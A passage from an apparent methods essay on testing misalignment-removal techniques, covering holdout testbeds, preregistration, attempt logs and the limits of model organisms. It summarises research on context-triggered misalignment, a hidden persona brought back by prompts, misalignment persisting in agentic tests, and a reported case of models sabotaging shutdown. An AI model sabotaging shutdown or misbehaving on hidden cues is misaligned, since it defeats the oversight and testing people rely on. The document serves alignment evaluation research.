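If public organisms cannot serve as a holdout, a safety institute or another independent body could keep private ones, run each submitted removal method on them and report only whether the method passed. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a similar arrangement for journals, which would withhold part of a shared dataset and check each paper against it before publication.

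This would take far fewer than 184 organisms, because rejecting a weak method is easier than measuring its success rate precisely. If the holder has 15 independent organisms and passes any method that succeeds on at least 14, a method that works on only half of all organisms would pass about once in 2,000 attempts. Even if a team submitted 40 such variants and adapted each one to the previous verdict, the chance of a false pass would be at most 2%. A method that works on 95% of organisms would pass 83% of the time. With ten organisms and no failures allowed, the chance of a false pass would be at most 4%, but the 95% method would pass only 60% of the time.

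*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how a gatekeeper can fail. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company that could hide the lower score would have moved ahead of those four models by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Chatbot Arena's users constantly write new prompts, so selective reporting can inflate a ranking even when the test material is fresh.

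Some of the researchers had submitted their own models to the site, which gave them a stake in its rules and inside knowledge of how it worked. They recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and give all developers the same strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Both recommendations suit a private testbed well.

The study also found that companies could collect test prompts because the site sent them to the companies' own servers. In a further experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. The holder of a private testbed should therefore run the removal methods itself and keep both the organisms and the treated models. This takes computing time, and developers have to trust the holder with their unpublished methods.

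Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the private organisms are too fragile or too robust. The holder can reduce this problem by publishing the results of positive and negative controls. It can also release a few practice organisms made with the same recipes, so that a good method does not fail merely because its developers chose an unsuitable learning rate.

The holder can use a set of model organisms for one round of tests, then publish the weights and replace the set. Other researchers can then verify the scores and look for flaws in the organisms. This applies sample splitting to model organisms, and the main constraint is how quickly the holder can build new ones.

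A team without access to a private testbed can finalise its method and then ask someone else to build a new organism. The method cannot have overfitted to an organism that did not exist during its development. An outside builder is preferable because the team might build an organism that suits its method, even unintentionally. New organisms may be easier or harder to repair than the old ones, just as the new ImageNet images were harder, so the builder should test an untreated copy, an untargeted-training control and at least one older method alongside the new method.

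The new organism provides its full evidence only the first time the team uses it. If the fictional team revised its method after each failure and passed within five independent tries, confidence would rise from 11% to only about 36%, compared with 70% after a first-try success. After the first failure, the organism is part of the development process, so the team needs another one to test the next version.

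## Preregistration and required reporting of attempts

Readers outside the fictional team usually cannot know whether a success on a new organism came on the first try. Three kinds of commitment can make this known, and each addresses different biases.

### Three commitments

In a **preregistration**, researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they see any results. This limits researcher degrees of freedom, because anyone can compare the finished paper with the plan. If the plan lists every test, readers can also correct for multiple comparisons. Preregistration does less to reduce publication bias, because a team with a disappointing result can still abandon the paper, although a public registry would show that the study was planned.

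A **registered report** goes to a journal before the experiment starts. Reviewers assess the introduction and methods, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the team follows the plan. This addresses publication bias as well as flexible analysis.

An **attempt log** lists every method, variant and run, including the failures, without limiting what researchers do. Readers can use it to estimate the winner's curse and to see which attempts researchers made after seeing earlier scores. The log covers only the team that keeps it, so it omits other teams' failures.

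The fictional team needs a log for its 40 variants and a preregistered plan for its test on new organisms.

### Evidence that they change results

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that results in psychology supported an article's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but only 44% of 71 registered reports. They think less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports plausibly explain part of the difference.

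If both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses equally well, and unpublished failures explain the whole difference, then only about 3% of negative results would have reached print under the ordinary system. Briggs and colleagues estimated a similar figure, 3.8%, for null results in political science. The real share may be higher than 3%, because researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as a surprising finding they want to replicate.

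The difference is smaller when ordinary preregistrations are included. Vaccaro cites work by Schäfer and Schwarz, who found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of those without preregistration. The median effect in the preregistered papers was less than half that in the others (0.16 against 0.36).

Preregistration works less well when plans are vague or researchers depart from them. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) reviews mixed evidence. Van den Akker and colleagues found that about half of preregistered psychology studies failed to report all their planned hypotheses. Van Drimmelen and colleagues observed medical researchers making some decisions in a registered trial in the Netherlands without considering any alternative, and researchers can't register choices they don't know they are making. In economics, Brodeur and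 colleagues concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant.

Preregistration also has drawbacks. Lakens (2025) summarises a survey of 288 researchers in which about 62% had preregistered a study and time was the main barrier. *Reproducibility* notes that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, but that researchers recommend it overall. The paper proposes making preregistration mandatory in AI research, where publication venues do not currently require it.

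### Would better theories help more?

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject two arguments for preregistration. The stronger argument is that preregistration makes statistical tests more informative by solving problems such as multiple comparisons. The weaker one is that it prompts researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They reply that a test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model, and that there is little reason to expect a preregistered plan to improve the theory.

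The first part of this reply applies to removal claims. A team could preregister 200 prompts, a judge and a cut-off in full detail and still have only one observation for a claim about new organisms.

But Szollosi and colleagues go further, arguing in a passage Lakens quotes that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary". That requires a theory detailed enough to settle the design, and no theory of misalignment specifies which judge to use or how many bad answers are acceptable. Researchers have to make those choices themselves, and without a plan they can make them after seeing the scores. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek and colleagues, 2019) defends preregistration on the narrower ground that it reduces flexibility researchers do not notice, though making decisions in advance takes practice.

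### Honest plans that still mislead

Maziarz describes a problem that would remain even if every plan were complete and every team followed it. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design can change a result. Teams therefore have a reason to register whichever design they expect to be publishable. Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. A drug company might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, or compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the side effects. Even if each team runs its trial honestly, the literature as a whole can resemble one researcher trying different options until something works.

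Pre-hacking would be easy in alignment research. Westover and colleagues found that backdoors are easier to remove from LoRA model organisms than from fully fine-tuned ones. A team that knows this could preregister a test on LoRA organisms, follow its plan exactly and still pass with a useless method.

Having someone else choose the organisms would help, as would including untargeted training as a control. If the organisms are fragile, the control will pass too.

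### Vaccaro's proposal for AI experiments

Vaccaro argued in a position paper at ICML 2026 for preregistering behavioural experiments that use AI agents as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Like removal studies, these experiments have many defensible designs and are inexpensive to run. The paper lists 31 choices that can change a result.

| Group | Number of choices | Examples |
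|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | 5 | Model version, temperature, token limit |
| Scaffolding and environment | 5 | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Prompts | 5 | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | 3 | Tasks, scenarios, samples per condition |
| Response processing | 4 | Refusals, retries, validity rules |
| Analysis | 6 | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions |
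| Reporting | 3 | Undisclosed pilots, omitted models |

A removal study adds at least four more: the organism, the training seed, the training settings, and the checkpoint that the team reports.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number influence a later estimate. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. An anchoring index of 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

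The results ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could choose three models from different families and report consistent, human-like anchoring, while another defensible choice would show none. The range probably overstates how much two careful papers would disagree, because each specification uses one question and most studies would average several. Vaccaro offers the exercise only as an illustration.

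The proposed preregistration template asks researchers for:

- the exact model version, settings and full text of every prompt
- the judge's version and instructions, and the rules for excluding answers
- the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will interpret it
- the history of pilot testing, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses
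- every model and prompt in any robustness check, with a commitment to report them all
- a statement that data collection has not begun

Researchers can still adapt a study if they register the decision rule first. For example, they might commit to using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. They need only label exploratory work as exploratory. They may also depart from a registered plan if they disclose and justify the change.

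### Six objections and Vaccaro's replies

1. **Experiments are too cheap for preregistration to matter.** Horton and colleagues see little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable result. Researchers can also reanalyse existing studies endlessly at almost no cost, yet registration of such reviews now has wide support.
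2. **Researchers can game it.** A team could explore widely and then register only the version that worked. The template therefore asks about pilot tests. People can still lie, but a written record makes lying riskier.
3. **It favours significance tests.** Researchers can preregister an estimate, a prediction or a performance measure just as well as a p-value.
4. **It discourages chance discoveries.** Researchers can still report surprises as long as they label them as exploratory. A surprise that holds up in a preregistered follow-up is also more credible.
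5. **Any single specification is arbitrary.** This is a real limitation, but a team can preregister a whole set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results.
6. **Open code is enough.** Open code lets others reproduce the published analysis, but it does not reveal the versions that the team tried and dropped. Reviewers rarely have the time or money to search for them.

The reply about gaming is the least reassuring, because the team's own account is the only evidence of what it tried before registering. The objection about open code is stronger for removal methods than for behavioural experiments. An outsider with the code can reproduce the old result and also test the general claim by applying the method to a new organism, though someone has to build that organism and run the test.

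### Do cheap experiments make preregistration pointless?

Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt. A team would need 20 attempts on average to get a lucky pass, which would cost $20 at Horton and colleagues' price of $1 per attempt. Spending $59 would give the team a 95% chance of at least one lucky pass. One of Chen and colleagues' agents could make 20 attempts in about ten hours. Vaccaro is right that when a lucky pass is so easy to get, a success means almost nothing without a record of the attempts behind it.

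But low costs also make results easier to check. If a team claims that its method works on new prompts, anyone with the treated model can write new prompts and test the claim for a few dollars. That test would be better evidence than a registered plan. A claim about new organisms costs more to check, because someone has to build each organism, confirm that it misbehaves and apply the method. Horton and colleagues accept that preregistration works for expensive experiments, and these tests are more like those.

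A team can get around a check that relies on the date of its plan. It could run a quick experiment in the afternoon and register the plan the next morning, or register 20 plans and publish the results of only one. Testing on a model organism that nobody builds until after registration prevents the team from running the experiment first. If the registry lists every plan a team has filed, readers can see the unpublished ones.

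### What a plan for a removal claim should fix

Here is a possible plan for the fictional team, assuming the method is final and the team discloses its 40 variants as pilot work.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Organisms | Three new organisms of the same kind, which another group builds from different base models after registration. Each must misbehave on at least 80% of prompts before treatment. |
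| Seeds | Three training runs per organism. The organism's score is their average. |
| Controls | An untreated copy, untargeted training of the same length and learning rate, and a treatment that should work. |
| Judge | The exact model version, its full instructions, the prompts, and the rules for refusals and incoherent answers. |
| Cut-off | An answer is misaligned if it scores below 30. An organism passes if at most 10% of its answers are misaligned. |
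| Capability limit | General ability falls by no more than 5 percentage points. |
| Stopping rule | The team treats all three organisms and adds no others, whatever the early results. |
| Definition of failure | An organism fails if it exceeds the cut-off or the capability limit. The claim fails if any organism fails. |

The 80% requirement matters because some attempts to build an organism fail, as when the consistency training study dropped a misbehaviour that rarely appeared. Discarding an organism before treatment is reasonable, but discarding it afterwards lets the team hide a failure. The outside group could prepare a numbered list of reserves so that the team cannot choose the replacement.

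The prompts need as much care as the judge, as the gap between the eight standard questions and the 48 preregistered ones showed.

A capability limit is useful only if the test can detect a breach. If a model scores about 70% on 200 questions before and after treatment, and the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes around 650 questions.

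The plan should also specify what the team will conclude if a control gives an unexpected result. If untargeted training passes on all three organisms, for example, the team could agree not to claim any advantage for its method. If an organism does not respond to the treatment that should work, the team could report that organism's result as uninformative.

Finally, the plan should cover accidents. A team might allow reruns after a hardware fault but not after a disappointing score. If a treated model produces only gibberish, the run should count as a failure.

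### What three new organisms add

Suppose the three organisms are independent and a good method has a 90% chance of passing on each. The table shows confidence in the team's method after each possible result.

| Result | False-pass rate 5% | False-pass rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new test | 11% | 10% |
| No organisms pass | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One passes | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Two pass | 81% | 7% |
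| All three pass | 99.9% | 39% |

Three successes multiply the odds by 5,832 (18³) if the false-pass rate is 5%, but by only 5.8 (1.8³) if it is 50%. The second column starts at 10% because the best of 40 variants would almost certainly pass a test that lenient, which makes the original success worthless as evidence.

On the lenient test, two passes out of three lower confidence from 10% to 7%, because the one failure lowers it more than the two passes raise it. The team would need eight passes in a row to get above 90%. It would do better to find a stricter test, and its controls would help show whether it needs one.

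Preregistration matters because the calculation assumes that the team tested only these three organisms. Suppose the team secretly tests ten and reports three successes. A reader who suspects this knows only that at least three of the ten passed. That reader's confidence is 92% if the test is strict and barely above 10% if it is lenient. Preregistration therefore matters most when the test is lenient and selective reporting is easy.

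The 99.9% also depends on the simplifying assumptions that the organisms are independent and that every method passes either 90% or 5% of the time. If all three organisms share a weakness, so that a method always passes or fails on all of them together, they count as one test and confidence rises only to 70%. A method that works on half of all organisms would pass all three tests one time in eight, and the lower bound on the success rate after three successes is only 37%. Three passes therefore make it very unlikely that the method is useless, but they do not establish that it is reliable.

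Requiring a method to pass on all three organisms is also strict, since a good method would do so only 73% of the time. If the plan allowed one failure, a good method would pass 97% of the time, but a useless method's chance of passing would rise from 0.01% to 0.7%. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it beforehand.

### What an attempt log should count

Suppose the fictional team trained each of its 40 variants with three seeds and scored five checkpoints from every run. That makes 120 training runs and 600 scores. If the team reported the best of the 600 scores, counting 40 attempts would understate the search, while counting 600 would probably overstate it because checkpoints from the same run tend to pass or fail together.

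The simplest solution is to record every score and label it with the variant, seed and checkpoint. Readers can then group the scores as they see fit. Each entry should also give:

- the date, the organism and the training settings
- what changed since the previous attempt, and why
- the score on every test, including capability tests
- whether the run finished and, if not, why the team stopped it

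Abandoned runs matter because a team may stop when the early results look poor. Informal checks also count. If a researcher chats with a treated model for five minutes and then drops the variant, the team has rejected it based on results, even without a score.

Some parts of a search cannot appear in any log. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that researchers have more experience with popular models, so they start with better ranges of settings. Some methods also require far more resources per attempt, or more effort to implement, than others. Giving two methods the same number of attempts therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. A team that starts from another group's published settings also benefits from that group's unrecorded failures.

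Logging takes little effort if software does it. Dodge and colleagues cite Sculley and colleagues' recommendation that researchers keep a time-stamped document of results throughout a project. Chen and colleagues' system went further and froze each agent's description of its method before training.

Such reporting was rare when Dodge and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials used to find them, and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

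### Performance as a function of search budget

Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the result that a team should expect from the best of n attempts, for every n up to the number it made. Researchers can calculate this from scores they already have:

expected best of n = Σ v · [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of scores no higher than v. The term in brackets is the probability that v is the best of n random draws from those scores.

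Suppose a team tries five variants, which reduce misbehaviour by 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 percentage points. The second column of this table uses the formula, and the third uses a correction from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

| Variants tried | Expected best reduction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 61 | 64 |
| 3 | 67 | 71 |
| 5 | 73 | 80 |

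The original formula's estimates are too low on average because it allows the same score to be drawn twice. The corrected version averages the best result over every possible group of n different attempts. Tang and colleagues also found that, in simulations with 50 scores, 95% confidence intervals calculated the usual way contained the true value for the best of 20 only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later introduced confidence bands for the whole curve. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) describes a way to extend the curve beyond the attempts made, which helps show whether a new method is better or has just had more tuning.

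On these curves, the method that seems best can change with the number of trials. In one experiment by Dodge and colleagues, a simple text classifier did better than a neural network with fewer than ten trials and worse with more. In another, they estimated that it would take 55 trials and 18 days of GPU time to match a published question-answering result whose paper had not reported its tuning.

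A team comparing removal methods could apply the same rule to attempt budgets. If its new method had 40 attempts and a rival method had five, the team should compare the expected best of five for both. If the rival wins despite having fewer attempts, more attempts would not reverse the conclusion. The extra attempts may explain the new method's advantage if it wins only when all 40 are counted.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are random draws from a fixed set of options. But researchers usually choose each variant after seeing the last score, so the order of the results matters. The curve also doesn't correct for the winner's curse. It estimates the best score a search will find on this testbed, and that score is still likely to be lower on a new model organism.

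### Would a registry work for alignment research?

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, the AI safety researcher Aaron Scher outlined a registry linked to a venue for negative and neutral results. Researchers would submit their plans beforehand and, ideally, be guaranteed publication. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments. Automated researchers might eventually use thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

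Scher concluded that this was probably not a good idea, for several reasons:

- **Quality.** A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a method if the team was not competent. Someone would have to review the submissions, and the people best able to do so might have better uses for their time.
- **Cost.** Researchers may not want to write up failures for a venue that their colleagues do not respect.
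- **Private work.** Some safety research would never enter the registry.
- **Dangerous information.** The registry might draw attention to hazardous research. Leaving that research out could create revealing gaps, and so could a registered study that never appears.
- **Participation.** The registry would be useful only if many researchers joined.

Scher was less sure about the argument from gaps, because it would imply that any clear map of the field is harmful. The post suggests small grants for writing up negative results and public support from senior researchers as cheaper alternatives.

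A registry limited to removal claims would avoid some of these difficulties. It could accept an attempt log in a standard format instead of a paper, so teams would spend less time writing. Positive controls would help readers judge whether a failed attempt was competent. For sensitive work, the registry could keep the plan sealed and publish only its date and the number of plans the team has filed. Companies could still keep their work out of the registry, so it would be most reliable for methods that outside teams can test on public organisms.

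MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in October that *The Alignment Journal*, the field's new peer-reviewed journal, was open for submissions. Its published acceptance criteria emphasise reproducibility but do not require preregistration or an attempt log. The journal pays its reviewers and publishes a review summary with every paper. Its organisers want more negative results, including refutations of published work. But they focus on conclusions that do not depend on a particular model, dataset or benchmark, and they normally decline training techniques that lack a principled basis and are justified mainly by performance. Many removal studies would therefore fall outside the journal's scope.

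When a reader asked whether the journal might accept papers based on their design, before the results were known, one organiser called this a low priority because they expected foundational work to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does. Requiring preregistration would also create a collective-action problem, because authors could take their unregistered experiments to another journal. The organiser considered a requirement too cumbersome for exploratory research and suitable only for late-stage work, such as medical trials, or for a major dispute that needs a decisive experiment.

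That is a good argument against requiring a plan for every alignment experiment, but a much weaker one against requiring a plan for the final test of a removal method, which comes after the exploration and may influence whether a company relies on the method. The fictional team could have tried its 40 variants freely, kept a log, and registered only the three-organism test.

Vaccaro suggests that funders make preregistration a condition of their grants, as some already do for clinical trials. A funder of alignment research could require a plan for each confirmatory test and a log of the attempts that led to it. The requirement would apply wherever the team later published, so funders would not have to wait for journals to act.

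## What no statistical correction reaches

If the fictional team's method passes its preregistered test on three new organisms, confidence that it works rises to 99.9%. That figure applies to organisms of the same kind, tested with the same kinds of prompt. A company would also want to know whether the method can repair a model that became misaligned by accident, and whether the repair holds in untested situations.

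### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

Statisticians divide the error in an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Testing more prompts, seeds and organisms reduces variance but not bias, which is a consistent error in one direction. Researchers can estimate some biases, such as the winner's curse, from the number of attempts and the spread of their scores. But if a test measures the wrong quantity, they cannot detect the resulting bias from the scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover.

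Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and took this as a sign of self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. A thousand more runs would have given a very precise rate of sabotage without revealing its cause.

### The argument that discounts are beside the point

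A critic of statistical discounting could argue as follows:

1. Statistical corrections assume that future cases resemble the test cases.
2. Removal claims concern future models, which may differ in kind from today's organisms.
3. Therefore no correction can justify the step from the organisms to those models.

Shrinkage, lower bounds on a success rate and reusable holdouts all assume that the tested organisms are a sample from the population the claim is about. The test set does not have to match future cases exactly, because researchers who have tested some cases of every important type can give more weight to the types they expect to be common. Reweighting fails only for types missing from the test.

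Whether the models differ in kind depends on the claim. A developer that finds sycophancy in its own model, trains it away and retests the same model is not extrapolating to another model. For broader claims, there is evidence that even closely related organisms can differ. Earlier work found that organisms trained on different harmful data shared a very similar "misalignment direction" in their internal activity, which suggested that a correction taken from one might repair another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a test of this on two versions of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code version's direction from the medical version significantly increased the medical version's misalignment, while removing the medical version's own direction reduced it.

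Biologists have to justify a similar inference from mice to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes one account, by Levy and Currie, in which background knowledge of shared ancestry and mechanisms supports the inference. Researchers often know a language model's ancestry but rarely know the mechanism behind its misbehaviour. The two Olmo organisms show that shared ancestry is not enough to support the inference.

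The forum post *on model organisms 1* compares models built to misbehave with mice bred to develop a disease. Mouse cancers typically occur in young, healthy animals, while human cancers often occur in old people with weak immune systems. The post expresses doubt that the AuditBench and "Sleeper Agents" models are very representative of natural deception. But AI researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can rerun something close to a real training process and see whether the fault appears.

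Resemblance may also be unnecessary if the organism is harder to repair than any real model. Francis Rhys Ward calls such a model a worst-case organism in *Three types of model organism*. A method that succeeds on one should also succeed on easier cases, but it is difficult to show that the organism is harder in every way that matters. A commenter on Ward's post objected that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out.

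The critic is therefore right that a correction cannot justify the step to a different kind of model, but discounts are still useful. A result that fails on its own testbed needs no further test, and a discount often reveals such a failure with little work. Once readers know about the team's 40 variants, their confidence that the method works even on similar organisms is only 11%, so they have little reason yet to ask whether it works on natural misalignment. Worst-case organisms are an exception, because a method that fails on one may still work on an ordinary model.

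### Three fixes that passed the standard questions

Dubiński and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sound measurement can support the wrong conclusion. They studied three mitigations for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the harmful training data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. An inoculation prompt is an instruction, used only during training, that makes the bad behaviour seem expected or acceptable. It is meant to keep the model from misbehaving once the instruction is removed.

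All three could bring misalignment on the standard questions close to zero. The researchers then added cues that resembled the training data. For the insecure-code models, the cue was a system prompt instruction to give the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
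| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The fish recipes show how ordinary a cue can be. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

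Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that harmful training both shifts a model's behaviour in general and teaches it to behave badly in particular contexts. The mitigations reduce the general shift but can leave some of the context-specific behaviour. When a cue appears, the model misbehaves as broadly as in ordinary emergent misalignment, and not only on topics like code or fish.

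The mitigations still reduced misalignment when cues were present, and often eliminated it when they were absent. Without mitigation, prompts that evoke coding raise the insecure-code GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%, so 22.3% with mitigation is probably a real improvement. After 10,000 harmless chats, even the rate with cues was only 0.41%, a large success by most standards.

Inoculation had the most mixed results. In one experiment, the training data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, and untreated models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes brought the persona back. Inoculation worked better when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers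 that it had generated itself. The original inoculation prompt then produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

Some of inoculation's apparent benefit may come from the change of prompt alone. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports experiments in seven settings. In several of them, some irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, also suppressed the unwanted behaviour at test time. In the insecure-code setting, rewording the inoculation prompt many times during training eliminated its benefit. The experiments used one seed per data point, and the size of the effect varied greatly between settings. But they suggest that inoculation studies need an irrelevant prompt as a control, just as removal studies need untargeted training.

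These experiments are all small and artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from a more realistic setting at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. Misalignment vanished on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents. Many safety benchmarks would miss this, since 68% of those surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) use only isolated, single-turn exchanges.

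### Why more seeds or a registered plan would have missed it

For each mixture of code and chat, Dubiński and colleagues trained at least three models and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions, or 2,400 answers in total. A hundred times as many seeds would have given a more precise estimate of the rate on standard prompts, but that rate would still have been below 0.4%. If the team had preregistered the eight questions, the judge and the cut-off, it could have followed the plan perfectly and reported the same reassuring figure, because neither preregistration nor more seeds would add a prompt with a coding cue.

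Suppose a share w of the prompts in real use contains the cue. The overall misalignment rate for the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code is then at most about

(1 − w) × 0.4% + w × 22.3%

This is 1.5% if one prompt in 20 contains the cue and 11% if half do. The standard test sets w to zero. If researchers know the cue, they can test both kinds of prompt and estimate w from records of how people use the model. If they don't, the 22.3% is missing from their data, and no calculation on the answers they have can recover it.

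A plan that included prompts resembling the training data would have exposed the problem. The cue was fairly easy to guess here, because the researchers had the harmful data and earlier work had found higher rates in coding contexts. A company whose training data comes from many sources may not know which examples were harmful. It can broaden its tests, as EMERGE and the work on longer prompts do, but it cannot be sure of including the right cue.

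More seeds do help once researchers have found a cue. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in 90% of answers. From a single training run, researchers could have concluded either that the cue was harmless or that it almost always triggered the behavior.

### How an organism's construction shapes the conclusion

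Parts of a testbed other than its prompts can also mislead. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used two small base models and seven training methods. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the organisms showed it about equally often. They then tested how well four interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, revealed the quirk.

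The results depended heavily on how the team built the organism. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms. The team also made 96 "students" by training a different base model on an organism's answers. The same tool identified the students' quirks only 16.3% of the time, even though the students showed them about as often as their teachers did. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks, tools and base models.

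Repeating the training would not have revealed this problem. When the team retrained the cake-baking organisms with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed. A researcher with one recipe and many seeds could have reported a precise result that did not hold for another recipe. The study is limited in that its quirks are benign and its models have only about a billion parameters.

Organisms can also have faults unrelated to the intended misbehaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the organisms it tested had much less coherent preferences than their base models. They also followed instructions less well, although most still did well on a test of general knowledge. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before training. A group of organisms mentioned a fictional AI model or laboratory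 from their training documents in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI.

This was an informal note after two or three weeks of work, and readers disputed some of it. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained those models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format, and that the team's core results came from other models. Another commenter thought that most of the evidence of damage was weak, and that such changes mattered for tests of auditing tools but not for emergent misalignment. Arcadia Alignment notes that a test of mitigations may need a severe organism more than a natural one.

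Wang and colleagues propose checking that every organism shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces natural-looking outputs. Before they retrained their 80 organisms, chat quality averaged 85.7% of the base model's level and the naturalness of written reasoning only 46.7%. When they re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, one tool revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

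Readers cannot apply a standard discount to results from unrealistic organisms, because the evidence does not show that these organisms always make tools look too good. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made quirks harder to detect, whereas Wang and colleagues found that organisms that behaved more like the base model were easier to read. In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, the relationship changed with the planted bias. Better chat quality went with weaker traces of a gender bias (a correlation of −0.40), and better medical accuracy went with clearer traces of a racial bias (+0.49). These are correlations, and optimising an organism for a realism score could make the score misleading.

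Most of this evidence concerns tools for inspecting models. The most direct evidence on removal methods is the difference Westover and colleagues found between LoRA and fully fine-tuned organisms. A team testing a removal method should therefore use organisms built in several ways and report results for each construction method separately.

### What a fixed black-box test cannot establish

A black-box test examines only a model's answers, not its weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves that no such test can guarantee that a model will stay aligned after further training. The paper calls a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one update of any size on a given dataset.

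The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. Suppose the last part of a network multiplies its input by one matrix, W₁, and then by another, W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

The model with the new weights answers every question exactly as the original does, so no amount of questioning can distinguish the two. But training adjusts each matrix by an amount that depends on the other matrix, so the same update can affect the two models very differently.

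In a one-number version, both models multiply their input by 1, the first as 1 × 1 and the second as 100 × 0.01. Each is trained for one step to answer 0.9 when the input is 1, with squared error and a step size of 0.1. The first model's answer moves from 1 to 0.98, while the second's jumps to about −99 because the large weight magnifies the change to the small one. Bakman and colleagues show that, with at least two hidden units, someone can choose A to make the updated model give any forbidden answer they want.

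The formal proof makes several assumptions:

- A robustly aligned network exists, and a simpler network can approximate it as closely as desired.
- The final part of that network consists of two linear layers and outputs a single number.
- The update is one step of gradient descent on squared error, and all earlier layers stay fixed.
- The model makes some error on the update data, and certain quantities in the calculation are neither zero nor perfectly aligned with one another.

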